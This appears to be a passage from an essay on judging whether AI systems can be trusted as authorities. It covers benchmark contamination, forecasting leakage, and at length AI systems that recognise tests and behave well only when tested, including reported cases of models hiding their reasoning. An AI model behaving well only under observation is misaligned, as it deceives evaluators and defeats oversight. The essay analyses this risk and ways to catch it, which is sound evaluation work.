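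General-purpose models are uneven too. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2, using tools, answered 74.2% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many academic subjects. On the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI systems real freelance projects, its work was at least as good as a professional's on only 41.3% of projects. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, but someone who chose the model for its exam score would get work worse than a professional's on more than half of these projects.

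Exam results can also be inflated if the questions were in the training data. The public text that developers use includes many published tests and their answers. Suppose a model has memorised 30% of a test's answers and would get half of the other questions right. It will score

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 65\%$$

although its real ability is 50%. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues checked for this by writing new school arithmetic problems to match a well-known public set. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, but the leading models hardly did.

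Answers to questions about the future can't leak this way, because nobody knows them yet. But researchers sometimes save time by testing forecasting systems on past events and trying to hide the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system with a Brier score of 0.108 on such questions, against 0.111 for superforecasters. Its creators found that 1.65% of its search results contained leaked information. If leaks had revealed the outcomes of just 3% of typical questions, that would explain the system's whole advantage. A novice should give more weight to the Metaculus results, where the bots had to answer before the events happened.

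### When a system can tell that it is being tested

More or better testing can reduce all of these problems, but it may not help with a system that behaves differently during tests. Suppose one AI system is trustworthy and another is strategic, meaning that it behaves well only when it detects a test. If the strategic system always detects tests, both systems pass every time. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so no number of passes can help a novice tell the two systems apart.

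A strategic AI system may have all the skill that a test measures, unlike a forecaster who stays calibrated without knowing anything. The tester wants to know whether the system will use that skill the same way when nobody is checking, and the test can't show this if the system knows it is being tested.

Models can often recognise tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed several models a mix of test and real conversations. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

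In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had repeated a security exercise in which one of Anthropic's Claude models had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have been better behaved, or they may have been better at noticing tests. We can't tell which from the lower attack rate alone, and a novice who saw only that rate wouldn't know there were two possible explanations.

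Researchers can look for such suspicions in a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less dependable. In December 2026 the institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

A strategic system that detects most tests, rather than all of them, is much easier to catch. Say that it detects each test with probability $r$ and misbehaves whenever it misses one. It then passes $n$ separate tests with probability $r^n$. If a trustworthy system always passes, the likelihood ratio of a perfect record is

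$$\frac{1}{r^n}$$

If an untrustworthy system recognises 99% of tests and passes only those, a record of 100 passes favours trustworthiness by only 2.7 to 1. If it recognises 95%, the same record favours trustworthiness by about 170 to 1. So it is worth making tests even slightly harder to recognise, for example by building them from records of real work. The tests also have to differ from one another, because a system that recognises one will probably recognise its near copies.

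Testers can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that seemed to represent being tested, and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests, which suggests that its ordinary results had made it look better behaved than it was. This method only works if researchers find the right patterns, and ordinary users can't use it.

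Another remedy is to check real work instead of staging a test. In the Utah renewal pilot, physicians review a random tenth of prescriptions after the system has issued them, so the system cannot predict which ones will be checked. A strategic system could be sure of avoiding detection only by behaving well every time, in which case it would pose little danger to patients. But physicians find a bad prescription only after it has gone out. That may be acceptable for an acne cream, but not for a decision that could kill many people the first time it went wrong.

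### Is reliability enough?

Suppose the current version of an AI system has a long record on similar questions, and nothing suggests it behaves differently when tested. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to make it an epistemic authority, a source people should defer to because it is better placed than they are to know the truth.

Some hold that an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them. Marchal and colleagues cite several philosophers who deny that AI systems have justified beliefs or intend to communicate as humans do. Others hold that only reliability matters, including Lange (2025), who argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that some AI systems already seem to serve as authorities, so we should doubt that authorities need beliefs.

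A further dispute is about what someone should do with her own opinion once she has found an authority. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that the authority's judgment should replace her own reasons instead of being added to them. The case for this rests on track records. Suppose an AI system gives the right answer to 90% of yes-or-no diagnoses and a doctor to 70%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the system is right in

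$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} \approx 79\%$$

of cases. If the doctor knows nothing else about the case, she will make more mistakes every time she trusts herself instead.

Lange objects that replacing one's own reasons with the system's answer encourages people to treat the system as infallible and leaves them no way to notice its mistakes. He thinks they should add its answer to their other evidence. The same example partly supports him. The doctor should accept the system's diagnosis when it differs from her own, but she should be only 79% sure of it. If she ignored her own opinion, she would be 90% sure, and she might not order a second test that the patient needs.

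A novice usually has no medical opinion to add, so the two views differ little for her. Lange's list of reasons to withhold deference is more useful. She should hesitate if the question lies outside the area where people have tested the system, if it shows bias or keeps making errors, if an equally reliable source disagrees, or if she knows something relevant that it probably didn't consider. A patient can notice without medical training that the system never asked about her allergy.

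Lange also says that AI systems don't show the signs that reveal a human expert's failures, such as hesitation or incoherence. That seems too pessimistic, because a chatbot that answers yes to two opposite questions has plainly failed, though the user has to think to ask both.

Hurricane forecasters already defer to a model whose successes they can't explain. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher, says in Meszaros that this makes forecasters a little uncomfortable, because they like to know why a forecast is right. People in Isaias's path could benefit from the model without an explanation, since it predicted from the start that the storm would hit the western Florida Panhandle while conventional models pointed towards Louisiana. An explanation would be more useful for a storm unlike any in the model's training data, because someone who knew why the model usually worked might recognize that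 it would fail this time.
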